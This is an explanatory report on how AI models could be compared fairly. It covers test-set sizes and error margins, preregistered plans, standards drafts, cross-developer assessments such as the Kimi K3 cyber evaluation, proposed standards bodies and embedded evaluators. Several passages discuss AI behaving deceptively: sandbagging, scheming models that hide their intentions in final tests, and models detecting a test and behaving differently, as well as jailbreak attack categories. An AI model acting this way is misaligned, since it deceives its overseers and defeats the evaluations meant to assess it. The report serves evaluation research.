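Suppose testers want to compare two models on 200 questions about software flaws, and a program marks each answer right or wrong against a key. If they followed the Network's proportions, they would use 4 questions for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. The next table compares this split with one that saves most of the questions for the final test. It assumes that both models score near 50%, that the questions are independent, and that each model attempts each question once.

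| | Network's proportions | More final questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory questions | 4 | 4 |
| Tuning questions | 146 | 46 |
| Final questions | 50 | 150 |
| Margin of error for one prompt's tuning score | 8 points | 14 points |
| Margin of error for the final gap between models | 20 points | 11 points |

With only 50 final questions, one model could lead by 15 points through chance alone. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of items usually matters more. The second split is better for comparing two models, but it gives testers less evidence for choosing between prompts. They may therefore miss a good one, which matters more for a model that is sensitive to prompts. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow the margin of error, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But the test is small for this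 purpose however testers divide it. Without the question-by-question comparison, they would need about 390 final questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points.

Before they get access to either model, the testers write a plan. It allows 20 prompts per model and specifies how they will choose the best prompt, how many attempts they will allow, how they will treat refusals and which comparison they will report. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering such plans in advance. The paper borrows the idea from medicine, where most countries require researchers to register the methods and analysis of clinical trials. Testers may still change the plan, but they have to record and justify the change, so readers can see if they dropped an unfavourable comparison.

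Registering a test plan is more convincing when an outside tester does it than when a developer does. A developer has access to its own model throughout training, so it could run the test first and then register a plan that it knows will give a good result. An outside tester's access usually has a start date that others can check. A registered plan can also be bad, and new models often behave in surprising ways, so some departures from the plan show that the testers were paying attention.

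The testers then try their 20 prompts on the 46 tuning questions. If every prompt has a true score of 50% for model A, and chance affects each result separately, the highest-scoring prompt would still score about 64% on average. On the 150 unseen questions, that prompt should score about 50%.

They also keep a record of every prompt they try, including the failures. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. In a comparison, the record also shows whether one model got more attention than the other.

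On the final questions, model A gets 96 right and model B gets 81, a gap of ten points. The testers read the responses and find that the scoring program rejected ten correct answers, nine of them B's, because of their format. For example, it rejected "port 443" because the answer key had only "443". After the testers correct the program and score both models again, A has 97 right and B has 90, a gap of less than five points. Neither gap exceeds the margin of error, but the correction removes more than half of A's apparent lead.

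The correction is fair because the testers applied it to both models' stored answers without rerunning either model. They could do this only because they had kept the full logs. The Network recommends keeping every input and output, the judge's responses, and details such as the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.

If B had instead misinterpreted the instructions, the testers would need a new prompt and a new run to fix the problem. But they have already seen how B does on the final questions, so those questions would in effect become tuning questions. The honest course is to report the original score, describe the later run as a departure from the plan, and use fresh questions if a better estimate is worth the effort.

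The corrected program also needs a new version number. In the Network's example scheme, a change from version 1 to version 2 marks a significant design change, smaller changes mark additions and adjustments, and the smallest mark bug fixes. The correction is only a bug fix, but it raised B's score by six points, so a small version change doesn't guarantee that old and new scores are comparable. The testers should therefore apply the fix to every earlier model in the series.

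### What existing guidance covers

The Network's guidance covers only automated tests of language models, mostly tests of ability, and is for outside testers who use existing tests. It leaves out safeguard tests, propensity tests, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people. So it doesn't directly cover AISI's simulated networks, Gray Swan's attack contests or the replays of the July incident, though the Network says many of its practices apply to agents too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the Network's first on best practice and says the next will pay particular attention to agents.

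The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document about automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST published it as a draft in January 2026. The Network still cited that draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, praises the draft's structure but objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent a model is.

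In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It introduces a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own needs, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". The two drafts don't really conflict, because a hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how it would perform there, and doesn't need a score that a bank could compare with its own. But a collection of customised assessments, even good ones, won't produce a ranking of models.

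The Frontier Model Forum's report describes how the industry tests for dangerous abilities and recommends different set-ups for different purposes. When developers compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, it advises them to apply prompting techniques consistently to both. When they test for a specific ability that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, it advises them to match elicitation to the likely attacker. This is close to the Network's answer, but the report explains the second case more clearly. It doesn't cover tests of new safeguards or of whether a model is aligned.

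The most detailed proposal for safeguards is *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). It is the successor to the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, but MLCommons (2026) says it is a method and not yet a benchmark. The researchers sort attacks by how they manipulate the model, such as by encoding or rephrasing a request, and assign each prompt to exactly one category. Testers sample attacks from all the main categories, write several versions of each, and run every request with and without the attack. They also check the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of attack.

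Categories like these let a protocol fix the mix of attacks while the prompts change. When a prompt becomes too well known, testers can replace it with another from the same category. But the replacement might be stronger or weaker, so they would still need to try both prompts on the same models. The method also covers only attacks that fit in a single message, and many serious attackers will send several.

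| Document | Status | Main subject | Advice on set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Published July 2026 | Automated tests of language models | Depends on the purpose |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests, including of agents | Balance comparability with realism, cost and best performance |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | AI systems of all kinds | Customise to the organisation's needs |
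| Frontier Model Forum report | Published April 2025 | Dangerous abilities | Consistent for comparisons, matched to attackers for specific threats |
| Maple and colleagues' method | Published February 2026 | Single-message jailbreaks | Same categories of attack, with and without the attack |

None of these documents sets out a protocol for propensity tests, and OpenAI explicitly leaves the question open in its recommendations. Propensity tests may need a different split between what is fixed and what is left open. A fixed scenario becomes less useful once models recognise it, and its exact wording can affect the results too much. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that tests of AI systems' values can produce very different results depending on simple aspects of their design. A protocol could instead fix the procedure that produces scenarios: the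 kind of temptation, the tools available to the model, the model that plays the environment, and the stages of misbehaviour that count. Names, settings and wording could then vary between scenarios. Testers would average over many scenarios and report how often each model showed signs of recognising a test.

### Is it too early for a standard?

When NIST outlined a proposed international standard on AI testing in 2025, it said it did not expect the draft to contain specific recommendations on test methods, because the methods were changing so much. TechNet's *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025) welcomed this approach. TechNet is an association of technology executives whose members include many leading AI developers, so it speaks for companies that would have to follow a stricter standard.

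A good argument for this caution is that tests can become outdated before a standard is finished. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) considers a related proposal, a standard list of abilities that would give early warning of danger, and notes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to develop a standard. AISI's expert hacking challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. If a committee had chosen those challenges at the start of a three-year process, by the end they would have been nearly useless for telling the leading models apart.

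In response, the same work suggests that companies could first agree through a faster body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and that national and international organisations could then build on the result. It cites SERT, a standard for measuring servers' energy efficiency that began with an industry consortium. The speed of progress is also a much stronger argument against fixing the questions than against fixing the procedure. Rules about separate final items, complete logs and equal numbers of attempts would have been as useful in 2023 as they are now.

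Another objection is that developers will train their models to do well on any test that becomes official. ISED says greater alignment between testers can make results easier to compare, but warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST's AI 200-2 draft raises the same problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

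The usual answer is to keep test items private. NIST has a programme that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ISED also recommends using unpublished items as a control. If a model scores 85% on the public items and 60% on private ones that were equally hard for older models, it was probably trained on the public items or very similar ones. A small private set isn't enough, because a developer can use the published items to generate thousands of similar ones for training. ISED therefore argues that testers need to withhold a large proportion of the items.

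Keeping test items private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the items for mistakes, as they could with the answer key in the example. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send the items there, so they need the developer to agree not to keep or study them. Each round of tests adds to the risk that some items will leak.

The hardest objection to answer is that standard tests favour whatever is easy to score. The Network itself warns that automating a test pushes testers towards things a machine can mark, which may only be stand-ins for what they care about. The record so far supports this worry, as Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for known risks defined in advance. Keeping test items private doesn't help, since a private test can be just as narrow as a public one.

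A common protocol could reduce the problem by reserving some testing time for open-ended searches for failures that no existing item covers. The findings wouldn't count toward the common score, because nobody could compare them fairly between models, but they could become items in the next version. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that outsiders submit newly discovered failures and receive credit when a later version of the benchmark includes them.

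A common protocol needs regular revision, which also helps when tests have become too easy. MLCommons plans to review its categories periodically while keeping results comparable over time. Setting the revision dates in advance gives a developer less reason to suspect that testers changed the test in response to its model's score.

After a revision, testers need to run the same models on both versions for a period, starting while the old version still separates the models. If three models score 60%, 75% and 88% on the old version, their scores on the new one show roughly how the two scales relate. If they all score 98% or 99%, testers learn almost nothing from the overlap, because the old version no longer measures the differences between the models.

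Overlap also depends on the older models still being available. Developers withdraw models, sometimes within a year or two, and outside testers can't rerun a closed model after that. A protocol could avoid this problem by including a few open-weight models in every version of a test. Testers can keep copies of those models, along with the software that ran them, and use them as fixed reference points throughout the series.

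## Who could run the same tests on every developer's models?

Someone has to run a common protocol on models from competing companies. A university, two rival developers and several governments have tried versions of this. Their access to the models largely determined what each could compare.

### Attempts so far

In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University released *HELM Safety*, a collection of five public safety benchmarks that they ran on 24 models. They first looked for results that developers or the benchmarks' creators had already published. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark had a full, current result. GPT-4o had none, and no benchmark had results for more than five of the models.

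HELM Safety filled the gaps by giving every model the same questions and scoring. But it covered only violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, so it couldn't show which models were most useful for hacking or biological weapons. Its questions were public, so developers could train later models on them. One of its benchmarks consisted of 38,961 attacks that people had aimed at Anthropic's early models, and these may not have been equally hard for every company's models.

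OpenAI and Anthropic tried another arrangement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models that could interfere with the testing. Both companies' models therefore went through the same tests, but OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because access differed and each company knew its own models much better. Some of the results also didn't clearly favor either company's models. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

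Elon Musk has since proposed extending the idea so that the main American developers and a few Chinese ones examine one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If eight companies each tested the other seven's models, they would produce 56 assessments using up to eight different sets of tests. Readers could compare results within each set, but each set would come from a competitor of the companies being tested.

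Governments have fewer commercial reasons to favour one company. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise of their international network. They all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, multilingual ability and a kind of factual error. Because there was only one model, any difference in the scores must have come from the testers or from chance. A later exercise on AI agents, which AISI lists as "Agentic testing", was meant to improve the institutes' methods and didn't rank models.

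### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, agencies of two governments, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of models from different developers. CAISI is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside American models and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

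The institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench in this case consisted of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Last Ones is the simulated company network that AISI had used before, and an attack on it has 32 steps. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 28.5 |
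| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws on which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the samples are small. If two models were equally good and each made ten attempts, there would be only about a 2% chance of a result as uneven as one success against seven. The gap between the two leading models, which succeeded six and seven times, could easily be due to chance.

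The institutes switched off the safeguards around the closed American models but tested Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place. This difference could have made Kimi K3 look weaker, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the gap.

A bigger limitation was that the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. They normally use a method inspired by item response theory to combine results from many tasks. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores also covered other kinds of hacking. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at browser flaws, its overall score is too low. The institutes gave the score a wider confidence interval, but that can't account for kinds of hacking they didn't test.

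The American institute also had a stake in how a Chinese model compared with American ones. Outsiders can check part of the work, since ExploitBench is public and Moonshot AI had planned to release the Chinese model's weights within days. They can't easily repeat the tests of the American models, because the public versions have their safeguards on.

A single institute's new results can also be hard to compare with its earlier ones. In December 2025, NIST published results on how often models agreed with Chinese government talking points. It had added questions since an earlier report, and warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

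NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test items private, looks more like a shared test. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that organisations contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, developers submit models, and NIST supplies common data, measures and scoring. The first round was due to start in August 2026. Its tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet compare dangerous abilities. It is also voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can choose not to take part.

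### Why equal access is hard to arrange

An ordinary account gives testers only the public model, with its safeguards on. To test the model's underlying ability, they need the developer to provide a less restricted version, and perhaps the model's private reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. If one company provides all this and another provides only an account, the tests will be unequal even if testers follow the same protocol.

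Governments have obtained some of this access by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new testing agreements with the American government. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can use dangerous material that a company couldn't hold, but outsiders are unlikely to see enough detail from those tests to check a comparison.

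Time is another constraint. SecureBio had only 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its final report. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs in sequence would take about three weeks. Testers can run them in parallel, but if they find a mistake in the set-up, repeating the runs takes about two more days. A developer that gives testers a month will get a more thorough test than one that gives them a week, and its model may look more dangerous as a result.

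Skilled work can cost more than computing. Twelve successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run. If testers spent 40 hours looking for a good set-up for each of 20 models, they would need 800 hours, or about five months of one person's time, before they ran the final tests. They would also have to build new networks as models solved the old ones.

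Most of these arrangements depend on developers' goodwill. An outside tester that publishes a damaging result may worry about getting access to the next model, even if the developer never threatens to withhold it. Voluntary testing also affects which models appear in a comparison, because developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to decline.

The tested model may also differ from the one that customers get. A developer may retrain a model or change its filters after the testers have finished, sometimes in response to their findings. AISI recommends considering new tests after significant changes to a deployed system, such as a model update, a new tool or a higher limit on how much text it can read. It also lists outside developments, such as a better agent framework, that can make a model more capable without any change by the developer.

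Testers could partly remedy this by repeating a small part of the test through an ordinary account after release, without telling the developer which account it is. They could then compare the new responses with the earlier ones, using statistical checks like those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. This would work well for safeguard tests, where the public version is the right one to measure, but not for tests with safeguards off, because an ordinary customer can't request a version without them.

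### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would run such tests routinely. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would write test protocols and, with federal agencies and national laboratories, test models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective, developers could not sell a model in the United States unless it passed.

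The proposal addresses several of the obstacles above. A legal requirement would make access less dependent on developers' goodwill, industry funding would pay for computing and staff, and one body could score every developer's models the same way. Hassabis wanted the body to write private tests, at first in consultation with the leading laboratories and later on its own. The companies being tested would therefore have some influence over the tests during the initial period.

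The body would replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter, so it would often have to rerun older models. It would also use benchmark scores to decide which models count as "frontier" and need a review. Developers could then gain from a low score, which they could get by testing a model lazily or training it to do badly. Hassabis suggests that the "frontier" label would carry prestige, which might offset this incentive, though probably less once reviews could block a release.

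Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, like the one that regulates aviation. OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. An agency that can block releases could impose one set of tests, while an international forum might leave each country to write its own.

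Demis Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The plan then lost its government partner. In September, Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

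Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. FINRA is a weak precedent because it has established enforcement powers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it.

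李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) reports that the working group was still discussing whether the new authority would test models, and that some members doubted CAISI had the resources for the growing amount of work. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. If the authority only wrote standards and certified auditors, each developer could still choose its own auditor, and differences between auditors would replace differences between developers. If it left out open models, it would have no results for some of the models that anyone can download and modify.

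The federal government has a testing framework, which the major companies reviewed at the White House in August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Officials could still use the framework to compare models fairly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had, and developers who hadn't reviewed it would find it hard to run the same tests.

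In October the White House and leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and a positive step that leaves open other questions about governing these systems.

National bodies also have limited reach. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that foreign developers would have little reason to submit to an American body except to sell in the American market. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory tests and a possible international oversight body. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that without coordination, companies could face a patchwork of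 overlapping national tests.

A patchwork of institutes takes up developers' time, and no single institute would have results for every model. Britain now coordinates the international network, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*. The network could reduce the duplication if its members accepted one another's results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes a similar arrangement, in which national institutes share methods and recognise trusted evidence. The 2024 exercise suggests a way to check whether that trust is justified. Before dividing up the models, the institutes could all test the same one and see whether their scores agree.

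### Evaluators inside one company

While the standards body was under discussion, Anthropic began to let outsiders examine the company from inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

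Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. This could help where ordinary propensity tests are weakest, because a model that hides its intentions in the final test may have shown them earlier.

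In earlier work, METR checked a specific claim by Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR read the argument and some unpublished material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

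No benchmark score could have established that. But the finding is hard to compare with another company's, because it is about how well an argument supports a claim. If a second developer claimed only that its risk was moderate, its report might pass the same kind of review even though its models were more dangerous. A reader who counted passes and failures would then favour the developer that had claimed less.

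Confidentiality also makes comparison harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't apply METR's reasoning to Google or OpenAI.

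Anthropic argues that without embedded evaluators, no outsider would see much of the relevant evidence, which could never be public because it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The company acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

Critics doubt that access alone is worth much. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, states the objection in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the most serious for comparisons, because an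 evaluator that a company can send away can't insist that the company take the same test as its competitors.

Testing can still be both deep and comparable. An embedded team is well placed to confirm facts that a common test depends on: whether the tested version matches the released one, whether a "helpful-only" model really has no refusal training, whether test items leaked into the training data, and how long staff spent looking for a good set-up. Teams embedded at each company could also run the same tests with similar access. They would first have to agree on a checklist, and their contracts would have to let them share enough information to check that they had all applied it in the same way.

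*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, combines the two approaches. Government agencies would define hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check compliance. Two developers' models at the same level would face the same requirements, provided the examiners used comparable tests to assign the levels.

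The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. This requirement would help evaluators get access, but their detailed reports would still be hard to compare unless the evaluators also had to use common tests.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter says that model evaluations must be rigorous in three respects:

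- **Internal validity.** The result must be scientifically sound within the test, without flaws in the method that could explain it.
- **External validity.** The result must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility.** Others must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Under the appendix, developers must also limit the risk of underestimating a model, including through sandbagging, and put as much effort into elicitation as realistic attackers could. They must also use qualified outside evaluators unless an exception applies, for example if they can't find any or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

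None of this requires a developer's results to be comparable with anyone else's. Two companies could both satisfy the appendix while giving their models different hacking tasks and token budgets and imitating different attackers. Reproducibility would let an outsider repeat each company's test, but only with the test code and data, which the code of practice doesn't require companies to publish.

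The code provides for comparison between models in one place, where it lets a developer do less testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is shown partly by the model scoring no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, which the developer chooses. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so the reference will usually be one of its own. This resembles tracking one company's models over time and does little to rank companies.

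### Crash tests and financial audits

People often compare AI model testing with the work of Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Euro NCAP publishes its protocol, applies it to every manufacturer and normally selects the cars itself, from dealers or production lines. AI testers could do the same for safeguard tests by using ordinary accounts. They could also toughen their protocol every few years and date each rating, as Euro NCAP does.

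Even for cars, a safety rating depends on when the car was tested. The Renault Zoe earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2013 and none in 2021, partly because Euro NCAP had made its tests harder and partly because Renault had fitted a side airbag that gave less protection. Buyers can compare the 2021 result with those of similar cars tested that year, but not directly with the 2013 result.

The analogy with crash tests fails in three ways. Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a closer parallel, because the cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Attackers also look for weaknesses in a particular model, and a crash test has no equivalent. Finally, the result of a capability test depends on the prompts and tools that testers find for each model, whereas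 a crash test doesn't depend on finding the right driver for each car.

Financial auditing is closer to what embedded evaluators do. An auditor sees confidential records, checks one company's claims and publishes a conclusion while withholding most of the evidence, much as METR did at Anthropic. But investors can compare two audited companies because both must follow shared rules about what counts as revenue or debt, and the auditor only checks that they did. AI developers have no such rules for "very low risk", so an evaluator can confirm that one developer's claim is well supported without making it comparable with a competitor's.

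In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early statement about its work, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar social ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Financial auditors aren't fully independent either, since the companies they audit pay them, but the law sets rules about conflicts of interest and lets courts and regulators punish auditors who break them.

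A modest improvement would be to report how thorough each outside check was. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, has proposed "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, similar to what developers already allow. If one model had passed a Level 1 check and another had passed a Level 3 check, a reader would know that the second check went deeper, although the first model might still be safer.
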